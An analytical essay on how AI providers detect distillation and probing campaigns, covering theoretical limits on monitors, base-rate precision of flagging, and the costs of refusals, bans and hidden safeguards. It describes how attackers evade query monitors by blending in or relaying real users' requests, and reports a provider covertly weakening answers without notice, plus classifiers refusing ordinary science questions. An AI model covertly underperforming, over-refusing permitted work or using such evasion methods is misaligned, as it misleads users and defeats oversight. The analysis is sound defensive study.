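The first step is true by definition, and it describes a common weakness of real systems. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that current safety systems struggle with ambiguous requests because they lack trustworthy information about who is asking and why. The third step follows logically. If a monitor flipped a coin for each account, the engineer and the prober would be equally likely to be flagged. More computing power would not help, because there is no difference to find.

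The argument could fail at its second step, which is an empirical claim. The house-fire letter satisfies it by design, but real attackers may ask for things that no customer wants. The conclusion also covers only attackers whose questions match a customer's, so a monitor might still catch all the others.

### When the questions overlap only in part

Let P(x) be the share of probing questions that have the text x, and Q(x) the share of debugging questions with that text. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

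TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text. The distance is 0 if both groups ask the same things equally often, and 1 if they never ask the same thing. It is also the largest gap that any set of texts can show between its share of probing questions and its share of debugging questions. The texts that a monitor flags form such a set, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(P, Q)

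If the distance is 0.10 and the provider accepts false positives of 1%, no monitor can detect more than 11% of probing questions.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 probing questions and 1,000 debugging questions. In each group, 900 are of kinds that both groups ask equally often, and 100 are of kinds that the other group never asks. The monitor can flag the 100 questions that only probers ask without flagging any from customers. If it may flag at most 1% of customer questions, it can also flag one in 90 of the shared questions, which means 10 from customers and 10 more from probers. In total, it can catch 110 of the 1,000 probing questions, or 11%.

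The best possible result is often much lower than this ceiling. Suppose the only difference is that 60% of probing questions and 50% of debugging questions mention an earlier refusal. The distance is again 0.10. But because half of debugging questions mention a refusal, the monitor can flag only one in 50 of the questions that do, so it detects 1.2% of probing questions.

Researchers have derived similar limits for particular kinds of detector. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. give upper bounds on the detection rate of defences that look for similar queries, and support them with tests on several datasets.

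### When a group of customers matches the attackers

Khilar proved a related limit for monitors that watch many accounts and raise an alarm about a whole week. It concerns law matching, which means that the queries of some benign group follow the same joint probability distribution as the attackers' queries. The limit is

detection rate ≤ α / π

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate the provider accepts, measured over weeks without an attack, and π is the probability that a matching benign group appears in such a week. If α is 1% and π is 20%, the monitor can detect at most 5% of attacks.

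Over 1,000 weeks without an attack, a 1% limit allows 10 false alarms. A matching group appears in 200 of those weeks, so even if all 10 alarms fall in them, the monitor flags the matching group only 5% of the time. A week with an attack looks the same as one of those 200, so the monitor also flags at most 5% of weeks with an attack.

The limit α/π is strict only when matching groups are common. If one appears in 0.5% of weeks, α/π is 200%, which rules nothing out. The provider could raise an alarm every time a matching group appears and stay within its false-alarm limit, though each of those alarms would still concern innocent customers. The proof also assumes that the match is exact and that the matching group's queries are independent of the rest of the week's traffic.

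No one has published a value of π for customers debugging refusals. Khilar's simulated maths team set off the main detector about as often as distillation did, which suggests that some benign groups come close to matching adversarial ones. This is limited evidence, because two groups can set off the same detector while differing in ways that a better detector could use.

Benign groups can also make a campaign harder to detect without matching the attackers, because the campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive benign group that week. Khilar shows that if an average week contains ν independent benign groups, the campaign must outscore all but a fraction of about α/ν of benign groups. With α at 1%, that means outscoring 99% of benign groups if there is one a week, and 99.98% if there are 50. The real chat traffic fitted this model poorly, since the threshold of the two-scale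 test stayed flat as the number of accounts grew. Khilar therefore uses the result only as a rough guide.

### Limits from cryptography

The limits above apply even to monitors with unlimited computing power, but only to the extent that attackers and customers send the same queries. Cryptographers have studied a different case, in which the attacker's queries differ from a customer's but no monitor could find the difference in a reasonable time.

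Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, consider someone who tries to learn an unknown function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, while an observer sees both. They call the learning covert if the observer learns nothing beyond what some random examples of the function would have revealed. The observer must not even discover what kind of model the learner is trying to build.

Covert learning has been proved possible for parity functions, which compute whether a certain set of input bits contains an odd number of ones, and for decision trees of moderate size. Both proofs assume the hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a hidden string of bits from many clues, some of them wrong. The proof for decision trees needs a stronger form of this assumption.

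The paper's main example of a learner that wants secrecy is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds. The company doesn't want the laboratory to resell the results or work out which molecular features it is interested in. So a customer can have an honest reason to conceal the purpose of its queries. Canetti and Karchmer also point out that someone copying a machine-learning model could use covert learning to get past a monitor, which they say raises concerns about monitoring as a defence.

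Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) develops this point for observational defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and stops them from copying the model. The paper proves that, if the stronger assumption about learning parity with noise holds, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a moderately sized decision tree can represent.

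In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that block harmful prompts. Their main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve.

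Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing power, including ones slower than the model. Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key.

| Subject | What follows for real language models | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Covert learning | No one can promise that query monitoring will detect extraction of every kind of model | That anyone can covertly copy a language model; the theorems cover functions that take strings of bits and return one-bit labels |
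| Observational defences | A general proof of security would have to exclude even some fairly simple models | That today's monitors fail against today's attackers |
| Prompt filters | A cheap filter cannot be guaranteed to work for every possible model | That any deployed model has such prompts; the proof constructs a model for the purpose |

Natural language makes a large practical difference. In covert learning, the queries look like random examples to the observer, but a monitor for an insurer's account would expect claim letters. To hide there, an attacker would need queries that are both plausible for that customer and useful to the attacker, and these theorems do not show how to construct them.

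Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed models behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, which shows that this can happen but not how often. Their main theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model it protects, though a provider using one would need much more computation per query.

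None of these assumptions is needed for the house-fire letter. The prober's queries contain no hidden difference for a faster computer to find.

### How long a small difference takes to show

Real campaigns often differ visibly from customer use. Anthropic says Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect Claude's reasoning and clean it for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning step alone, or about 2,800 per account. Few customers would send that many requests to clean up reasoning.

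A less obvious difference can still give an attacker away if the provider watches for long enough. The relevant measure is the relative entropy, D, which is the average amount of evidence that each observation adds when the attacker is the one sending it:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The best test that accumulates evidence over time needs, on average, about

ln(1/α) / D

observations to detect the attacker. Khilar applies this standard result to weekly scores, but it also works for single questions if they are independent. In the earlier example, 60% of probing questions and 50% of debugging questions mention a refusal. Then

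D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the provider needs about 230 questions. It could detect only 1.2% of probers from one question, but it would usually catch a prober who sent 300. If the two groups ask identical questions, D is zero and no number of questions is enough.

The calculation somewhat overstates the provider's ability to distinguish debugging from probing, because it assumes that the provider knows both distributions and can tell which questions come from the same person. It also assumes that the questions are independent, but in a debugging session the engineer chooses each variant after seeing what happened to the last one.

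Khilar also describes a test that doesn't require knowing how attackers behave and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. The test raises an alarm when its running total reaches 4.6. With 320 past windows of traffic for comparison, one week can add at most about 2.24. Two weeks fall just short, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to detect.

The attacker keeps learning in the meantime. To measure how much, Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. The main maths campaign typically triggered a weekly alarm in its first week, by which time the model had gained 8.8 percentage points. By the third week, when the stricter test raised an alarm, it had gained 12.7 points.

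A provider that knew which accounts to watch could restrict an attacker much more tightly. Khilar estimates that maths made up 1.48% of ordinary queries in this traffic. At the campaign's volume, twelve weeks of queries would include about 290 maths questions even if they all came from ordinary users. An attacker could add only about 51 more before an ideal monitor would be expected to notice. However, a provider usually needs evidence linking the accounts to know which ones to watch.

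### What attackers lose by blending in

Khilar's training experiment also gives the best available evidence that attackers gain less when they make their queries look ordinary. After 3,000 queries, the easily detected maths campaign had raised the small model's score by 10.4 points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. Few questions were both useful for training and hard to distinguish from those of real users.

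The result comes from one small model, one set of problems and two training runs per campaign. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs instead of a live model. The gains from undetected campaigns were 4 to 18 additional problems out of 400, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

It also applies only to a model that lacks the skill. When Khilar trained a different model that could already do some maths, its score rose by 9.8 points after 100 maths questions and did not improve further with 900. Questions that looked natural worked just as well, so blending in did not reduce the gain. Khilar's explanation is that this model only needed to learn the format of the answers. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses already build capable models, and the same may be true of those models for some of the skills the laboratories want.

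### Requests relayed from real users

A company can get plenty of natural questions by passing on those of its own users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, close to the roughly five that Khilar's simulated campaigns sent to match ordinary accounts.

Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests from some customers who used its models through coding tools. Anthropic says Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data, without giving those users Claude's answers. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the claims about Moonshot and DeepSeek as allegations and contrasts the relaying with bulk queries.

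If a relaying account's traffic has the same joint distribution as real users' traffic, Khilar's law-matching limit applies almost fully, because real users are present every week. With π close to 100%, an attacker would be flagged hardly more often than an innocent group.

Relayed queries may not exactly match those of direct customers. Khilar notes that a relay might mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only the most valuable requests, and either could leave a trace. DeepSeek allegedly made a selection of this kind by choosing users with coding tools, but many of Anthropic's direct customers use the same tools. The claim that monitors cannot detect relays from queries alone is plausible but untested. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

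Relays also serve people who have nothing to do with distillation. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *What the Middleman Delivers* that customers use relays for lower prices, easier payment or access to models unavailable in their region. *Real Money, Fake Models* identifies 17 widely used relays and describes researchers who use them because of tight budgets and pressure to publish. If the insurer bought its access through a relay, the engineer's 300 variants could reach the provider through an account that also carried a distiller's requests. Anthropic reported in February that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests.

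Checking a relay creates more traffic that looks like probing. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose factual questions that the real model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong, then sent them to each relay and to the official service. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model.

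In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 retested combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag, so a careful customer needs more than one check. Relay operators also have trouble telling queries apart, and an operator who wanted to cheat everyone except the testers would first have to recognise a test.

A provider can avoid some of these judgements by changing how it generates answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes answers collected across many accounts less useful for training, without requiring the provider to decide which accounts are hostile.

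### Probing that needs only a few questions

Reconnaissance, such as stealing a system prompt, may end before enough evidence builds up. Suppose a prober asks only five questions, and the only difference is again that 60% of probers' questions mention a refusal, compared with 50% of customers' questions. If a test may flag at most 1% of customers, even the best possible one detects only about 2.5% of such probers.

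Some reconnaissance is much larger. The laboratory that tested ways to get Claude to reveal its reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, and customers seldom need that reasoning in full. A monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting a campaign like that.

The prober with the house-fire letter is harder to stop. Khilar's undetected campaigns lost much of their value because the small model learned little about maths from ordinary questions. The prober can ask what a customer would ask and still get useful information. If the letter goes through once the word "arson" is removed, both the engineer and the prober have learned what they wanted to know.

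## How many alarms are false when attackers are rare

Many attackers ask things that customers seldom ask, so a monitor can catch some of them. How much a provider can trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that are adversarial. If that share is small, most alarms can be false even when the detector catches most attackers and flags only a small fraction of customers.

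### One detector and a million accounts

In an invented example, 1,000,000 accounts ask a model introspective questions in one month, and 500 of them are adversarial. A detector flags 90% of the adversarial accounts and 1% of the rest, which comes to 450 attackers and 9,995 customers. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts are adversarial, so a reviewer would have to check an average of about 23 to find one attacker.

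If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f]

| False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |

Catching more attackers would hardly raise precision. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught all 500 would still have a precision of less than 5%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 5,000 of the accounts were adversarial, the detector in the top row would have a precision of 31%. No provider seems to have published a base rate for introspective questions, and one would be hard to estimate because a provider knows only about the attackers it has caught.

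*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attacks. Even a detector that never missed an attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

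Axelsson also considered how the people reading the alarms would react to false ones. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most lose trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. In the example of the million accounts, a false-positive rate of 1% makes 96% of the alarms false.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies". If the provider checks the flagged accounts again a month later and the detector's errors are independent, it flags 405 of the 450 attackers a second time but only 100 of the 9,995 customers, and precision rises to 80%.

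But the detector's errors on debugging are unlikely to be independent. An engineer whose test suite sets off the detector in March will probably run the same suite in April. If the detector flags half of the wrongly flagged customers again, precision rises only to 7.5%.

### How common the questions are

A million accounts a month is plausible for a large provider. *How2Everything* (2026), a paper on how-to instructions, reproduces OpenAI's breakdown of ChatGPT conversations by type. Of those conversations, 0.4% were about the model itself and 8.5% were how-to advice, which the paper equates to tens to hundreds of millions of interactions a day. At that ratio, there would be at least several hundred thousand questions about the model a day.

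The paper applied the same classification to two public collections of conversations. Questions about the model made up 1.1% of WildChat, the source of Khilar's traffic, and 4.7% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both collections came from open public services, and the paper found their mix of questions skewed compared with ChatGPT's. A provider that took its base rate from such a collection could be wrong by a factor of ten, even before considering which users were adversarial.

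The category also only roughly matches introspective questions. It covers questions about a model's "capabilities or characteristics", according to a copy of the classifier's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. It therefore includes idle questions about what a chatbot can do, but probably not the 300 variants of the house-fire letter, which would count as requests for summaries. OpenAI's figures also leave out business accounts, where much of the debugging happens.

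### What bans and appeals reveal

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The figures below for late 2024 come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and most of the later ones come from the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 come secondhand from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article for developers.

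| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

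The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in that period, but the true number of mistaken bans could be far higher, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That estimate is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

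Some customers would rather open another account or switch to a competitor than appeal. Those who appeal have to log in with the banned account to reach the form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A reviewer may then look at the same 300 near-identical queries that set off the detector and uphold the ban. Customers who get a warning, a refusal or a deliberately worsened answer have no ban to appeal, so the count misses those errors.

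The figures also combine every reason for a ban. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms or being created in an unsupported location. A ban based on location can be correct whatever the person asked, so the totals can't be used to calculate the precision of a detector for probing. OpenAI invites users to describe their usage when they appeal, so the engineer could explain the claim letters, but its help page on deactivated accounts gives no numbers.

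Appeals succeed more often on online platforms in the EU. According to the European Commission, these platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. The comparison is loose because those decisions concern posts as well as accounts.

### Classifiers held to a low false-positive rate

The table of the million accounts assumes that the detector catches 90% of attackers at every false-positive rate. This is optimistic, because a stricter threshold lowers that rate but also misses more attackers.

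*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for classifiers that judge whether a text is safe. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained for the task, either answered at once or wrote out its reasoning first. Each text's score was the probability that the model gave to the verdict "unsafe". Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the threshold on this score was set to allow at most 1% false positives, the model detected 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

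The reason was overconfidence. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the model wrote about viewers who might fall for scams. Once harmless texts score as high as harmful ones, no threshold can separate them. Asking the models to state their confidence worked even worse and detected nothing at 1% on several datasets. Averaging the scores from the two ways of running the model recovered most of the benefits of both.

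These classifiers looked for harmful content, not probing. If their rates held for the million accounts, the version without reasoning would flag 200 attackers along with the 9,995 customers, for a precision of 2%. The version with reasoning would flag 69 attackers, for a precision of 0.7%.

Better models may avoid some of this. In GovTech's test, GPT-5.1 wrote a rationale before each verdict and flagged only 3 of 770 harmless messages, while catching 79% of attacks. But with 500 attackers in a million accounts, only about 9% of the accounts flagged at those rates would be attackers. Three errors are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need to test it on about 30,000 cases known to be benign and get no false alarms.

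### When a low average hides a high rate

A false-positive rate can be low on average but very high for one group. With reasoning and its ordinary threshold, the model that Chegini and colleagues trained averaged a false-positive rate of 15.3% across nine sets of safety tests. The rate was 6.7% on ToxicChat, which consists of messages from real users, and 44.1% on HarmBench, where the model judged other models' responses.

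The same could happen to customers who debug. Suppose that 10,000 of the 999,500 customers in the example run long debugging sessions, and that the detector flags half of them but only 0.5% of the others. It then flags 5,000 debugging customers and about 4,950 others. The average false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but about half of the false alarms fall on the 1% of customers who debug. Even with an average of 0.1%, the detector could flag one debugging customer in ten.

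This makes it hard to interpret the low volumes of false positives that Anthropic reports for its "reasoning extraction" category. A volume is a count, and the same count can go with very different rates. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 1,000 requests a month, all from customers who are debugging:

| Measure | Invented figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate over all benign requests | 1,000 of 100 million | 0.001% |
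| False-positive rate over debugging requests | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% |
| Precision if real extraction attempts are rare | 250 of 1,250 refusals | 20% |
| Precision if real extraction attempts are common | 99,000 of 100,000 refusals | 99% |

The last row may be more realistic for individual requests, because distillation campaigns send so many requests. Precision can then be high for requests and very low for accounts. Suppose the 500 attackers send 2,000 requests each, the 999,500 customers send ten each, and the filter refuses 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of customers'. It refuses 900,000 requests from attackers and about 100,000 from customers, a precision of 90%. But if the errors are random, those 100,000 requests come from about 95,600 different customers. A provider that banned every account with a refused request would ban about 191 customers for each attacker.

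A low count may be enough to decide whether to charge for a refusal, since a mistake costs the customer only the price of one request, but it would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

### How sure a provider should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is adversarial, C_F the cost of acting against an innocent customer, and C_M the cost of leaving an attacker alone. If the provider acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_F, because it does harm only if the customer was innocent. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p·C_M. Acting is cheaper when

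(1 − p)·C_F < p·C_M

Adding p·C_F to both sides gives C_F < p·(C_F + C_M), so the provider should act when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

The threshold depends on the action, because a mistaken ban harms a customer far more than storing their logs for a few extra weeks. In the table below, a miss always counts as 100 units of harm, and the values for a false alarm are invented. The last three columns show the results of applying the thresholds to the detector from the start of the section.

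| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | At 4% precision | At 31% | At 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the account's logs for longer | 1 | 1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Ask the customer to verify their identity | 25 | 20% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Ban the account | 900 | 90% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

At 4% precision, asking every flagged account holder for verification would cause about 250,000 units of harm to the 9,995 customers and prevent 45,000 units of harm from the 450 attackers. Even a flag from the strictest detector in the example doesn't justify a ban by itself.

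The rule assumes the action works. Logging doesn't stop anyone, and some attackers will pass an identity check with false documents. C_M should therefore count only the harm the action would prevent. If verification prevented only half the harm, C_M would fall to 50 and the threshold would rise to 33%, so a precision of 31% would no longer be enough.

Precision is an average over all flagged accounts, while the rule applies to each account's own probability. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 1,450 accounts. Suppose that 285 of the 300 highest-scoring accounts are attackers, or 95%, which is enough for a ban under the rule. The other 1,150 include 165 attackers, or 14%, which justifies keeping their logs for longer but not asking them for identification. A provider that used the average of 31% would ask all 1,450 to verify their identity and ban none.

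## What it costs to treat diagnostic questions as threats

The threshold for acting on a flag depends on how much harm a mistake does, and the harm values in that table were invented. The actual harm to a customer depends on how the provider responds. A refusal can break an application, but the customer knows it happened. If the provider secretly makes the model's answers worse, the customer can't tell whether a safeguard or a fault is responsible.

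### Refusals that the customer pays for

If Anthropic's "reasoning extraction" filter refuses the insurer's template because it has a field for reasoning, the staff get no summaries. The refusal arrives as a normal response, so software that checks only for errors may file empty summaries without alerting anyone.

The insurer also pays for the refusals. Anthropic charges for the customer's input in three of its five named refusal categories, including this one, even when the refusal arrives before any output. It says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. At that price, an engineer who overlooks the label and sends 1,500 test requests of 2,000 tokens each spends $30 on refusals.

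That sum is small compared with the cost of the engineer's time, and it is small for an attacker too. The laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests to find ways of revealing Claude's reasoning would have paid about $240 at the same price and length per request.

Refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limit, which caps how much it can send in a given period. If testing and the live application share a limit, heavy testing could hold up the application.

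For some categories of refusal, customers can have Anthropic automatically pass the refused request to another model. Anthropic recommends no such model for reasoning extraction, so those refusals stand under the default setting. When a substitute does answer, Anthropic generally keeps sending it the same conversation for about an hour. This can confuse an engineer who then asks "which part of this made you decline?", because the question may go to the substitute, which didn't refuse the request. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but the engineer has to think to check.

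### Warnings and bans

A warning can discourage work even if the provider never acts on it. At least one security researcher received one of OpenAI's o1 warnings, and users could only guess which words had caused them. That uncertainty gives people a reason to avoid the whole subject. Others may have stopped asking without complaining publicly, and their number is unknown.

A ban probably hurts the insurer more than it hurts a distiller. Anthropic reports that when it bans an account in one of the large proxy networks, a new account takes its place. Even without a replacement, a network of 20,000 accounts would lose only 0.005% of its capacity. The insurer may have only one account, and its staff would have to summarise the letters themselves until someone reviewed the appeal or moved the software to another provider.

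### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, plus extra safeguards. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

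Anthropic treated one other topic, the development of frontier language models, differently. Fable would still answer requests for help with it, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic's examples included software for training a model across many computers and the design of chips for machine learning. It announced these limits on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic later replaced the passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

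According to the passage, Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or adjusting the model's weights with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

These limits targeted a topic, not introspective questions, so they did not apply to a customer who asked why Claude had refused a claim letter. The safeguards against distillation were separate and visible. The episode still shows how customers react when a provider secretly alters answers, and why a provider might want to do so.

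Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but asked why it had not used one here. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several other critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

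Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It would now visibly send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories, and give software connected directly to the model a reason for the refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

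The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it first made the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

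The explanation makes sense, because each visible switch to another model shows a prober what the classifier catches, which is what the prober with the house-fire letter wants. To compensate, the provider has to block more requests near the boundary. On this view, customers whose harmless questions resemble an attacker's are blocked more often so that everyone else can know when they have been switched to another model.

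But thezvi thinks secrecy did more damage, because it also made users distrust answers that hadn't been altered. If Anthropic alters the answers to 0.03% of requests and users suspect it in 3%, for example, they distrust about 99 normal answers for every altered one. Visible switches to Opus 4.8 in ten times as many cases would have been less disruptive, thezvi argues, since users would at least get an answer and know which model it came from.

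Hidden limits cause distrust, but for debugging the more serious problem is that they can make test results misleading. An engineer who removes one phrase at a time assumes that the model receives the prompt as written. If the provider rewrites the prompt before the model receives it, the engineer is comparing two prompts they have never seen. If removing a phrase switches the safeguard off, the answer improves, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the phrase had confused the model.

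A hidden safeguard can also cause what looks like an ordinary malfunction. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) discloses that early prototypes of the hidden limits led to repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic does not report such failures in the version it launched. Still, customers who had spent that spring documenting real faults in Claude Code would have had no way to tell a failure caused by the hidden limits from an ordinary fault.

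### What the visible safeguards cost

When safeguards are visible, people can count the safeguards' mistakes. The day after Fable's release, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", which triggered a switch to the weaker model. A day later, the same question no longer did. Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions, but a session can contain many requests, so this isn't a rate per request.

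Fable also could not discuss its own system card, as thezvi found when writing about it. Opus 4.8 answered questions about the card instead. The card's long discussions of biological weapons and hacking may have triggered the topic filters, but customers still had to ask a different model about Fable's documented behaviour.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. This implies that Anthropic had come to see most of the earlier switches as unnecessary. Anthropic did not aim to remove them all. For the later Fable 5.1, it kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and acknowledged that its classifiers would still block some benign uses.

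*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the safeguards also disrupted independent benchmarks. Evaluators had to decide whether to count an answer from Opus 4.8 as Fable's and a refusal as a failure. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

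| Test | How often the safeguards intervened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Anthropic | 20.9% of trials | 84.3% for Fable, 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | First place, with Opus's answers included |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | No rate given | 93.18% with Opus's answers included, 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
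| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on tasks passed to Opus |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Fable ranked second on this test under one scoring method and 94th under the other. The gap between its two scores is the share of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

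The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked at the index would have thought the refusals hardly mattered, even though the model could have been close to useless for work in chemistry or biology.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want its private questions kept under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. In the invented table, keeping logs for longer was the least burdensome action. That may be right for most customers, but it was enough to stop an evaluator with a secret test from running it.

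All these figures come from filters for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. They show that a provider can misjudge harmless requests on a large scale, but they don't measure the error rate for introspective questions.

### The advice to alter answers in secret

Three months after Anthropic's apology, the US government recommended secret changes to model responses as a defence against distillation. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists three immediate actions for AI companies, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. One is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to SecureWorld, the agencies' examples include shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and changes in style.

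The case for secrecy is that attackers learn from an open refusal that they have been detected, and can then open new accounts or change their prompts. The Next Web reports that, according to the advisory, operators automatically switched to another route when one was blocked. Distillers who don't notice a change will keep paying for answers that are less useful as training data, and the provider gains time to investigate.

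This advantage lasts only until they notice. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of running quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and anyone else who reads the advisory now has a reason to do the same. A subtler change would take longer to find but would probably do less harm to the training data.

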